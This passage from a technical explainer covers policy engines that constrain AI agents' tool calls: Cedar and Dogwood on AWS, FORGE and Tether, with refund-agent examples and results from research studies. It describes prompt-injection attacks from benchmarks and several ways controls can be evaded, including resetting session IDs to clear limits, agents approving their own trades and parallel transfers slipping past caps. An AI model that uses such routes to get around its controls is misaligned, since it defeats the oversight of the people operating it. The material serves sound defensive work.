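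Even a secure channel depends on the person approving the requests. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that human approval was the control its security testers defeated most consistently during a year of attacks on real agent systems. Fatigue was one cause. In other cases, the system did not reliably ask for approval, or the attack consisted of small steps that each looked too minor to question. Microsoft gives no counts, so the size of the problem is unclear, but its testers had every reason to attack the other controls just as hard.

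The most obvious remedy is to hold fewer calls for approval. Suppose the agent proposes 400 refunds a day, 20 of them for $200 or more, and each takes a minute to review properly. Reviewing all of them would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the supervisor would soon start clicking "approve" without looking. Reviewing only the 20 large ones would take 20 minutes. Microsoft similarly recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do a lot of damage, and that fixed rules, not the model, decide when to ask for approval.

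The wording of the approval request also matters, because a manipulated agent that writes its own request can describe a suspicious payment as "resolve the customer's complaint". Microsoft advises building the request from the tool call and splitting combined actions into their parts. The supervisor would then read "refund $750 for order 12346" and would have to approve any change to the customer's bank details separately.

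## How are policies written, tested and changed?

Most company rules start as sentences in a handbook. Suppose the retailer's handbook says, "Refund agents may give refunds of less than $200 within 90 days." An employee can apply this rule with common sense, but a policy engine needs exact comparisons that someone has to choose.

AWS expects security, compliance and operations teams to write the rules for its gateway. Those teams don't decide who deserves a refund, though, so the manager responsible for refunds has to take part too. The retailer could divide the work like this:

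| Step | What has to be settled | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the sentence | What exactly "$200" and "90 days" refer to | Refunds manager |
| Choose the fields | Where each fact comes from and who can alter it | Tool developer and security team |
| Draft the rule | How to write it in Cedar or Rego | Security team |
| Check it automatically | Whether it fits the tools and the other rules | Software, with the drafter fixing errors |
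| Test it | Which decision is right for each sample request | Refunds manager supplies the answers |
| Dry run | Which real refunds it would have refused | Operations team, with the refunds manager |
| Enforce it | Whether it is ready to block calls | Security or compliance team |
| Revise it | Whether the change is intended | Refunds manager and security team |

### From a sentence to fields

The $200 limit could apply to each refund or to the total refunded on an order, and the 90 days could start at purchase or at delivery. If the time limit also applies to supervisors, it belongs in a separate ban, because a condition in the refund agents' permission restricts only those agents. Suppose the manager decides that the $200 limit applies to each refund, that the 90 days start at purchase, and that the sentence covers only refund agents.

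The engine then needs a field for each fact. AWS's *Policy Overview* shows that the gateway builds its request from the login token and the tool call, and neither contains the order's age. One of AWS's sample policies enforces a 90-day limit by reading the order date from the tool call, where a manipulated agent could change it.

To prevent this, the application can look up the order's age and overwrite whatever the model put in that field before the call reaches the gateway. (A rule can also compare the call with an earlier lookup, as the next section explains.) With the amount in cents and the age in days, the rule looks like this:

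```cedar
@source("Refund handbook, section 4")
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<retail gateway>"
) when {
    principal.hasTag("role") &&
    principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
    context.input.amount_cents < 20000 &&
    context.input.order_age_days <= 90
};
```

The first line is an annotation. It has no effect on the decision, but it tells later readers which sentence the rule implements.

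### Drafting in plain English

An engineer can write this by hand, or describe it in English and let AWS produce the Cedar:

1. A language model drafts one or more rules from the description. The author has to mention any custom facts from the login token, such as the role.
2. AWS generates a Cedar schema from the tools' descriptions and checks the draft against it. A draft that names a tool or field that doesn't exist fails here.
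3. A program called Cedar Analysis uses the kind of solver described earlier to look for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain an impossible condition.
4. Any errors go back to the model, which corrects the draft.
5. A person reviews the result and creates the policy from it. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, unused drafts disappear after seven days.

AWS adds that the service flags rules it cannot enforce. It also says the checks make the drafts significantly more accurate, but publishes no figures.

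An engineer at the consultancy Classmethod asked the preview version to make orders viewable but prohibit creating or updating them. In Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, the feature produced a `permit` for viewing and a `forbid` for creating and updating, and the engineer found it convenient for first drafts. The `forbid` is worth reviewing, though, because it adds nothing at first under default deny but would override any permission to update orders that a colleague added later.

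### What the solver finds

AWS gives examples of three kinds of error. One is a refund rule that can never permit anything because it requires the customer's tier to be "Gold" and "Platinum" at once, when the author meant "or". Another is a discount rule that accepts orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units, which is every order.

The third error involves two rules that look fine separately. One permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The ban covers every refund that the first rule permits and overrides it, so the permission never has any effect. AWS checks for such conflicts by analyzing the whole set of rules when an administrator attaches it to a gateway.

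Some findings flag behavior that the policy's author intended. For example, a rule that lets every signed-in user check shop opening hours is supposed to allow everything. AWS offers two settings for each policy, one that rejects it on any finding and one that ignores all findings. An author who chooses the second setting to get a harmless rule through also loses warnings about any real mistakes in it.

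A more basic problem is that the solver never receives the handbook, so it can show that a policy is consistent and fits the tools, but not that it matches what the organisation intended. Suppose the handbook allows refunds under $200, but the drafter forgets that the refund field is in cents and writes `amount_cents < 200`. The draft passes every check because the field exists, the comparison is between two numbers, some refunds pass and some fail, and no other rule conflicts with it. The agent can then refund at most $1.99.

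### Translating a whole policy document

A person can easily check one rule against one sentence, but checking a model's translation of a long document is much harder. Three studies from 2026 tried automatic translation on a larger scale, and all still relied on people to interpret the policy or check the result.

#### Medical records

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method much like AWS's. Gemini 3 Pro drafted Cedar rules, Cedar's tools checked them for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the original text.

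They tested it on MedAgentBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so an earlier team had written one with 88 rules, with help from GPT-5.2, and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their translation covers substantially more of the policy document than those 23 rules, but they give no count. Their published files contain 19 rules traced to the document, which cover 17 of its numbered clauses. Claude Opus 4.7 produced another 20 rules by converting the code of the handmade version to Cedar. These counts don't clearly support the claim of broader coverage, though they may not be comparable with the 23 hand-coded rules, because one clause can contain several of the 88 rules.

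The files document what the translation left out. Four sections have no rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself and explains its clinical reasoning. Some individual clauses are also missing, including one against filling in details the user never gave.

The translation also added a number that appears nowhere in the original policy, turning "Retrieve only what's needed" into a limit of 50 records per query. The base rule permits every action that no other rule forbids, which is the opposite of default deny.

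Two of the rules together reject any routine service request unless the agent leaves the priority out. One, from the document, forbids the agent to mark a request as urgent unless the user asked for that. The other, from the handmade code, rejects any stated priority except "stat", the medical term for urgent. A search for impossible conditions would miss the problem because some requests satisfy both rules, but a clinician reading the rules side by side would probably notice it.

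Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the policy. It blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even when the task involved no attack. They treat a high block rate as a sign of broad coverage, but it could equally mean that the rules stop legitimate work. The study did not measure whether agents could still finish their tasks.

#### Airline and retail customer service

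Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when software enforces a model's rules exactly as the model wrote them. They used τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations under a written policy and checks whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. A small open model, gemma-4-26B, extracted rules from the airline and retail policies five times. A program then checked the candidates and kept those that enough of the runs agreed on:

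| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as defective | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few runs produced them | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

The program also repaired five defective candidates in each domain. Four of the retail repairs concerned the same clause, which tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because this included the two lookup tools used for authentication, no conversation could have got past that step.

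A consistency check like AWS's would probably miss this deadlock, because the rule allows calls for authenticated customers. To detect it, the program needs information about which tools can make the condition true, which Yu and colleagues supplied in a table. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

The surviving rules covered much, but not all, of the two policies. The model found candidate rules in six of the eight airline sections and eight of the 12 retail sections. Yu and colleagues also compared the compiled rules with a set they wrote by hand. The compiled rules refused 97.4% of the airline calls that the handwritten rules would have refused, and 80.5% of the retail calls. One retail clause that the compiler missed limits where refunds may go. Even so, the share of data-changing calls that broke the handwritten rules fell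 from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

Some rules were too broad. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on every call to the flight-update tool for those tickets. This also blocked passengers from upgrading their cabin on the same flights, which the airline's policy permits. The handwritten rule had the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it by having another model review individual refusals against the full policy, then checking the disagreements against the transcripts.

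People also did much of the interpretation in advance by writing a vocabulary of 34 conditions, such as "cabin is basic economy", for three τ²-bench domains, with code to evaluate each condition. The model only had to match clauses to these conditions and to tools. This makes translation more reliable, but a company has to build the vocabulary for each new domain. Yu and colleagues work at Corners, which has published the enforced rules but not the compiler.

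#### Rules learned from tasks and attacks

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.5 to draft rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks, rather than from a company document. In each of ten rounds, a solver searches for any case in which the draft would violate a fixed list of safety requirements. If the solver finds one, GPT-5.5 revises the draft. Administrators review the rules before use. Without a company document, the drafted rules could account for attackers often redirecting payments, but administrators would have to add the retailer's $200 limit.

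The study used two benchmarks. AgentDojo gives agents office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and hides malicious instructions in the data they read. AgentDyn does the same with longer, less predictable tasks, some of which require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the AgentDyn results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
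|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Developed on AgentDyn, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Developed on AgentDyn, without human review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

The third row doesn't show the effect of human review alone, because those rules also came from a different model, with fewer rounds and less data. When two other models drafted the rules without review, the agent completed only about 30% of tasks.

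The last row shows how little a solver's approval can mean. Those rules met every safety requirement and stopped every attack, but they made the agent nearly useless on unfamiliar tasks. A requirement of the form "never do this" is easy to satisfy by refusing almost everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a broad sample of legitimate tasks. For the retailer, that would mean examples of refunds that must go through as well as ones that must not. (Other systems write a new policy for each task, which a later section covers.)

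### Tests with known answers

A unit test pairs a sample request with the decision it should get. The refunds manager can supply the answers without knowing Cedar, which makes tests a good way to compare the code with what the company meant. The most useful ones are close to a limit or leave something out:

| Sample refund | Expected decision | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| $199.99, order 12 days old | Allow | The limit is in dollars instead of cents |
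| $200.00, order 12 days old | Refuse | "At most $200" instead of "less than $200" |
| $150, order 90 days old | Allow | "Less than 90 days" instead of "at most 90" |
| $150, order 91 days old | Refuse | The rule ignores the order's age |
| $150, age missing | Refuse | The time limit is a ban that missing data disables |
| $150, user is a trainee | Refuse | The rule ignores the user's role |

A test of a rule that depends on earlier actions needs a sequence of calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists sequences with their expected decisions under most of its sample rules, and a team could turn these into tests. In one example, a transfer should go through if the agent has just looked up the receiving account, but not otherwise.

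A solver can supplement these tests. Cedar's command-line tool can check whether one set of rules permits only what another set permits. The retailer could write a separate policy that permits anyone to issue any refund under $200 and permits nothing else, then check after every change that the live refund rules permit nothing beyond it. The manager still has to confirm that the separate policy is right, but it contains a single comparison and rarely changes.

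### Dry runs

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, but a dry run applies the policy to real traffic without blocking anything. In AWS's dry-run mode, `LOG_ONLY`, the gateway evaluates each call and records the decision. In `ENFORCE` mode, it blocks the calls that the policy refuses.

The retailer's first dry run would probably reveal missing permissions, such as those for looking up orders and sending email. The refunds manager should then review the refunds the policy would have refused and a sample of those it would have allowed, because the manager can't tell from a log of refusals alone that a rule is too generous.

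On AWS, administrators choose the mode when they connect a policy engine to a gateway, so the mode appears to apply to all the engine's rules. To test one new rule while the old ones keep blocking calls, the retailer may need a second gateway.

Yu and colleagues show that a dry run can catch an error that structural checks miss. In a simulated telecom company, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler reversed this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, and the rule passed all the structural checks. The team then replayed the rule over recorded conversations. In those where the unrestricted agent had completed its task, the rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

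A rule with a high refusal rate may still be correct. In the airline recordings, the rule that requires a customer's confirmation refused five of the six bookings in successful conversations, mainly because agents often made a second change after a single "yes", which the rule was meant to prevent. Someone has to read the refused calls to tell whether the rule or the agent was wrong.

Replays and dry runs also can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. A live agent might ask the customer for confirmation and continue, or it might try another tool. These tests also reveal little about rare actions. The airline agents never issued a compensation certificate in a successful recording, so the replay did not test that rule. The retailer should watch the agent closely for the first days after it switches to `ENFORCE`, especially when the agent uses tools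 it rarely used during the dry run.

### Changing a rule

AWS lets companies define gateway policies as resources in CloudFormation, its service for setting up cloud systems from files. The retailer can then review and version its gateway rules like other code, and restore the previous version if a new one causes trouble. This works only if nobody edits the live policy in the console, because the file would no longer match what the gateway enforces.

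Policies may need to change when business rules or tools change. The refunds manager may raise the limit. A developer may rename the amount field, which calls for a new schema check, or add a second refund tool, which needs its own rule.

When the handbook changes, it is safer to keep the approved rules and edit only those that implement the changed sentence. Having a model translate the whole document again could alter rules that nobody meant to touch. Yu and colleagues compiled the same policy for AgentDojo's travel tasks twice with the same model, and the two versions guarded the calendar tool differently. One checked whether the user had named the event's title or participants. The other checked only that the user had asked for some change, and under that version a hidden instruction got the agent to create a calendar event.

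Small edits can mislead as well. AWS gives the example of a discount for orders of at least 50 units, with an exception for limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition to the exception. In shortened form, the change is:

```diff
 permit "apply bulk discount"
 when   { quantity >= 50 }
-unless { product is limited edition }
+unless { product is limited edition && quantity > 200 }
```

The new version permits more than the old one, even though it has an extra condition. The condition is inside the `unless` clause, which takes permission away. Both parts of the clause must now be true for the exception to apply, so it applies less often. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition units meets the 50-unit minimum. Under the old rule, the engine refused the discount because the product was limited edition. Under the new rule, the engine allows it because the exception also requires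 an order of more than 200 units.

| Order | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 73 limited-edition units | Refuse | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition units | Refuse | Refuse |
| 73 ordinary units | Allow | Allow |
| 40 ordinary units | Refuse | Refuse |

AWS also says that auditors without a technical background can understand a Cedar policy like this one. They may well understand a single version, but a reader can easily misjudge a change, as the example shows. Cedar Analysis compares the old and new policies over all possible requests. Here it reports that the refund rules are equivalent and that the discount rule has become more permissive.

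The analysis can't determine whether the company wanted the change, but the retailer could use the result to decide who has to approve an edit. An engineer can approve a tidied-up rule that the analysis shows to be equivalent to the original. A more permissive rule should go to the manager responsible for the discount, with the 73-unit order as an example, because the manager can judge that order without reading Cedar code.

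## How can a rule depend on what the agent has already done?

The retailer's rules so far decide one request at a time, so an agent could issue ten refunds of $150 in a row without breaking the $200 limit. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes other sequences that such rules allow because each call is acceptable on its own. In one, an agent looks up a customer's account, then sends money to a different account because the model made up the account number. In another, an agent approves an insurance claim and denies it seconds later.

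To catch these cases, an engine needs a record of what the agent did earlier, and what the record contains determines what a rule can check. Dogwood, a policy language from AWS, uses a list of tool calls with their times. FORGE, built mainly by university researchers, uses a graph of the messages and results that may have influenced an action. Tether, from Google DeepMind, puts sensitivity labels on files and updates them as the agent moves data.

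### Dogwood's list of past calls

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 as an extension of Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and `permit` and `forbid` rules combine as they do in Cedar. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block, which can refer to the history of a session, a series of related calls that share an ID.

According to AWS, each call can add several events to this history. A call that the policy allows adds a "request" event containing its arguments. If the tool succeeds, a "response" event adds the result. A refused or failed call leaves an "error" event. Rules can query these events in four main ways:

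| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event occurred within the time limit | The agent looked up this order in the last hour |
| `since within` | A condition has held ever since a matching event | No refund has completed since the last approval |
| `count` | The number of matching events | Refunds in the last five minutes |
| `sum` | The total of one field across matching events | Money refunded today |

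InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* traces the design to metric first-order temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators such as "since" to ordinary logic. "Metric" means that these operators can have time limits, and "first-order" means that formulas can contain variables, so a rule can require the order number in a refund to match the one in an earlier lookup. In this logic, "since" has an exact definition:

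```
"B since within w A" holds at event i if some event j,
no later than i, satisfies all of these:
    A holds at j
    the time from j to i is at most w
    B holds at every event after j, up to and including i
```

"Formerly within w A" is the special case in which B is always true. The interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra context field. Cedar then decides the request as usual.

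The retailer can use this to stop a manipulated agent from changing the order's age. The rule below shortens the names and leaves out the role check:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
    context.input.amount_cents < 20000 &&
    context.input.order_age_days <= 90
}
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"get_order"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
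        output.order_id: context.input.order_id,
        output.age_days: context.input.order_age_days
    }
};
```

The refund goes through only if a lookup in the last hour returned the same order number and age as the refund request, so the engine refuses the request if the model writes a lower age. The retailer also has to permit the lookup, or the engine would refuse it and the history would never contain the response that the refund rule needs. The rule still can't check whether the agent chose the order that the customer complained about.

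### Three transfers at once

An agent can send several calls without waiting for the first to finish, so a rule that limits a total has to settle when a payment starts to count. InfoQ describes AWS's example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. One version of the rule adds up completed transfers, using response events. The other adds up request events, including the one under review:

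| Transfer | Completed so far | Decision | Requested so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The two rules differ by one word, but with the response version, $6,000 leaves the account, because no transfer has finished when the engine makes its decisions. This can happen even though AWS's gateway handles only one authorization request per session at a time, because the engine can approve a transfer long before the money moves. Counting requests is safer for a cap, though a transfer that the policy allows and the bank then rejects would still count toward it.

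One-use approvals have a similar weakness. A rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. Two transfers sent together after a single approval could both pass, because neither has completed yet. Replacing `response` with `request` wouldn't work here, because each transfer would match its own request event and the engine would refuse them all. A safer design might give each approval a number and have the payment tool accept each number only once.

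### Mistakes that the solver no longer finds

Several of the sample rules in AWS's post don't do what the accompanying text describes. The example is a private-banking agent whose trades must meet several conditions, including a recent price check and a cap on the session's total. AWS writes most of these conditions as separate `permit` rules for the same trading tool. In Dogwood, as in Cedar, one matching `permit` is enough, so a $15,000 trade with no price check would pass under the approval rule, which permits any trade below $25,000. To require every condition, a policy writer would have to combine them in one `permit` or write the limits as `forbid` rules, as AWS's documentation does for totals.

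Another rule in the post is meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human advisor. Its `unless` clause is reversed, so the rule permits trades only when there has been no recent contact. The approval rule also looks for "approved" in the arguments of the approval call. If the agent can make that call, it can approve its own trade. AWS's *Temporal policies* has a better version that checks the approval tool's output and requires the approval to name the same stock and number of shares as the trade.

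For ordinary Cedar rules, a solver could find out whether any trade gets through without a price check. Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Policy writers therefore have to rely on test sequences, and would need one for each condition that a trade might skip.

### When the history starts again

The application that calls AWS's gateway supplies the session ID. A new ID starts an empty history, so an agent limited to $500 in refunds per session can refund $5,000 over ten sessions. AWS combines the ID with the user's identity, which keeps two users' histories separate even if they send the same ID, but the same user can still start an empty history with a new ID.

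AWS's documentation warns that a rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller, because the caller can reset the count. The claim in AWS's blog post that temporal policies "cannot be bypassed regardless of what the agent does" is therefore too strong. The retailer should at least have its application set the ID in code that the model can't influence.

The count also resets when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, because AWS ends the active sessions and the application has to start new ones with no history. To enforce a firm daily limit on refunds, the retailer would do better to keep the total in the payment database and pass it to the engine as an ordinary fact, taking the same care with payments in progress.

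Storing history can also slow evaluation as the event log grows, and the log may contain sensitive data from tool calls. On AWS, a temporal condition can look back at most 24 hours, a policy can contain up to three temporal operators, and the gateway and its tools must be in the same account and region.

### FORGE's graph of influences

A list of past calls shows their order but not whether one affected another. Suppose two of the retailer's agents work on the same job, and one reads a confidential price list while the other answers a customer by email. A rule that forbids outside email after either agent opens the price list would block the harmless reply.

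*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, first published in February 2026) describes FORGE, a system that lets rules depend on an agent's earlier actions. FORGE attaches to the code that calls the model and runs its tools. It stores each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and links one event to another when the first may have influenced the second. Before a tool runs, FORGE evaluates rules written in Datalog, the logic language from which Rego descends.

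Palumbo and colleagues use an agent that summarizes a vendor's document. The document contains a hidden instruction, and the agent goes on to read a sensitive internal file and attempt an email to an outsider. Their policy, with the names changed here to plainer ones, blocks the email:

```
Untrusted(x) :- StrangerWrote(x).
Untrusted(x) :- InfluencedBy(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Confidential(x) :- ConfidentialFile(x).
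Confidential(x) :- InfluencedBy(x, y), Confidential(y).

Deny(x) :- EmailsOutsider(x), Untrusted(x), Confidential(x).
```

The part before `:-` is true when everything after it is true. A stranger wrote the vendor's document, so it is untrusted, and so is anything it influenced. The second `Untrusted` rule refers to itself, so the engine can follow a chain of influence of any length. `Confidential` works the same way, starting from the internal file. The email depends on both the document and the file, so `Deny` holds. An email based only on a public document would not match.

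This is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by sensitivity or trust and keeps the labels attached as programs copy or combine the data. A summary of a "Highly Confidential" price list would keep that label, unlike the unlabeled Agent 365 summaries described in the section on data-loss prevention.

FORGE can't look inside a language model to find out which text affected an answer, so it links each output to every message in the history the model received. This is cautious, but for a single agent with one long conversation, an email counts as depending on everything the agent has read, relevant or not. The graph helps more when several agents have separate histories.

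CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids some of this by restructuring the agent. It fixes a plan from the user's request before handling untrusted data, then tracks where each value came from as the plan runs. An email address taken from a stranger's document keeps that origin even when the rest of the email is trustworthy. FORGE is less precise but works with existing agent frameworks.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the graph contains every relevant event and link. A missing link can hide a leak, and an extra one may make FORGE refuse an action unnecessarily. If code opens its own network connection without using the functions FORGE attaches to, FORGE neither records the connection in the graph nor checks it.

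### What FORGE did in tests

In a small trial, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini received a hidden instruction to email out top-secret plans. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent them in all five runs. With FORGE, it sent them in none and still completed all five ordinary tasks. The trial repeated a single attack, so it confirms little more than that the rules work as written.

MALADE, a drug-safety system with several agents, was a better test of the graph. Its agents query the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. The policy requires a supervisor's approval before they do this, and the approval must belong to the same running copy of the agent. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With it they made none, and all 15 final answers were still correct. Average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents had to get approval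 after a refusal and try again.

Rules can also help agents finish their work. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, FORGE raised average success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The gain was largest on tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call, at 31.1 percentage points for airline and 8.3 for retail. Blocking a call gave the agent a chance to correct a mistake before it changed the database. But Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

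The AgentDojo results show a much higher price for strict rules. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies in FORGE. One came from FIDES, an earlier information-flow design, and refuses any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Their own provenance policy instead checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. The table gives results for agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

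| Defense added to the reminder | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful call. Without the attempts that FORGE fully blocked, the attack success rate under the provenance policy falls to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded affected the agent's final text, which FORGE did not check in this test.

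The provenance policy is the better of the two FORGE policies because it nearly doubles the number of completed tasks at about the same level of security. But the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks is still about 21 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the attack rates may not carry over to current models.

FORGE makes a decision in under a millisecond at the median, even with 32 agents running, but it has no built-in operators for time. A limit such as "three refunds in five minutes" is simple to express in Dogwood, while in FORGE policy authors have to manage the timestamps by hand.

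### Tether's labels on files

Both designs have trouble with an agent that uses a shell. The command in the tool call may run a script that reads one file and writes another without either name appearing in the arguments. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) works from what a command actually does to the machine.

Their example involves a company's server inventory, which is sensitive, and a status report, which is public. The agent may read the inventory and may upload the report to an outside website, but the inventory must not leave:

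| Step | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks only the command must treat them the same way. Tether can allow one and refuse the other because the copy changed the report's label.

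A Dogwood rule could handle this case by forbidding an upload after a recorded copy from the inventory to the report. If the agent copied the data through a temporary file, the policy would need a longer rule, and another for each further copy. Tether passes the label along with each copy, so one rule covers a chain of any length.

The bookkeeping is simple. With levels that run from Public up to Secret, and T as the label of everything the model has read, the main steps are:

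```
agent reads file f        T becomes the higher of T and f's label
agent writes file f       f's label becomes the higher of f's label and T
program copies f to g     g's label becomes the higher of f's label
                          and the label of g's folder
program uploads f         allowed if both T and f's label are Public
```

Copying a file does not change T, because the contents go from file to file without entering the model's context. The agent can copy a sensitive file and then upload an unrelated public one. If it prints the sensitive file on screen, T rises and stays high, and the last rule blocks every upload. Sistla and colleagues left out an action for lowering labels because their policy didn't need one, but an agent that works for days would probably need one.

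For each command, Tether goes through these steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, so changes don't reach the real files yet.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open files, start programs or use the network.
3. It holds any outgoing network request at a local proxy.
4. It translates the record into actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks each against the policy.
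5. It keeps the file changes and releases the network request if the policy allows everything so far, or discards them if not.

In Rex, AWS's script runner, a refusal can leave a script half finished. Tether fixes this by discarding all of a refused command's file changes together, but it can't take back a network request it has already released.

System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with the contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them. This assumption avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

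### What Tether can prove

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, the proof-checking language that Cedar's developers also used. A policy author can state a property, such as "secret data never enters the model's context", and ask a language model to write a proof or find a counterexample. Lean checks the result, so the policy author doesn't have to trust the model. The team proved seven such properties for its test policy, and they hold for sequences of actions of any length. Cedar's solver, by comparison, checks properties of single requests.

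The proofs apply to the translated actions, so a proven policy can still let data out if Tether mistranslates the system calls. The team tested the translation by generating many ways to move the same data and by having an AI agent try to get around the system. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the developers fixed the gaps it found, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't prove that no gaps remain.

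### Tether's results and their scope

The main experiment replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Some runs contained only ordinary work, while others added a harmful side task:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Ordinary runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

These results are strong, but they cover only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The team left out runs that used background processes, databases or outside services it could not imitate. It also left out attacks that break no rule about data or access, such as a malicious change to code in a file the agent may edit.

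In the team's analysis, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would require a judgment about content. A stricter policy that bans background processes and database access could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. Many companies would find that ban impractical because their coding agents need a database to do ordinary work.

The false-alarm rates may also be somewhat optimistic. Sistla and colleagues ran drafts of the policy on benchmark traces and revised it until it stopped blocking too much ordinary work, so a company with different software could expect a higher rate at first. However, 50 of the 74 false alarms were edits to protected files that the task had not requested, and a cautious administrator might want to know about those anyway.

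Blocking even 5% of ordinary runs is a lot when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block that one along with about 50 ordinary runs. Someone would have to review them all, which would bring back the approval fatigue described earlier.

### Choosing what to record

No head-to-head test of Tether and Dogwood exists on these benchmarks. Sistla and colleagues could not run one because Strands Box, AWS's sandbox built on Dogwood, has a restricted shell that doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs. But the designs differ enough that their strengths are fairly clear:

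| | Dogwood | FORGE | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Tool calls and results in one session, with times | Messages, calls and results, with possible influences | Labels on files, network hosts and the model's context |
| Best suited to | Approvals, order of steps, rate limits, totals | Influence and approvals across several agents | Leaks through files and scripts |
| Checks before use | No solver analysis of temporal conditions | Searches for contradictions and redundant rules, not always complete | Machine-checked proofs over sequences of any length |
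| Main gaps | Other sessions, data moved inside a tool | Actions outside its instrumentation, no time operators | Databases and background processes unless banned, harmful content, no counts |

Dogwood is the natural choice for the refund agent because most of the retailer's rules about sequences concern approvals and totals, and AWS already runs the language in its gateway. FORGE becomes more attractive if several agents share work and some of them read confidential files. Its code is public, but the retailer would have to supply accurate facts about which inputs are sensitive or untrusted.

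Tether makes most sense for the retailer's programmers, whose coding agents run shell commands all day. It is still a research prototype with slow tracing, and it currently decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitation websites in its tests. It also can't count, so a coding agent with access to the payment system would need a separate rule to stop the ten refunds of $150.

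## How much harm do policies prevent, and how much work do they block?

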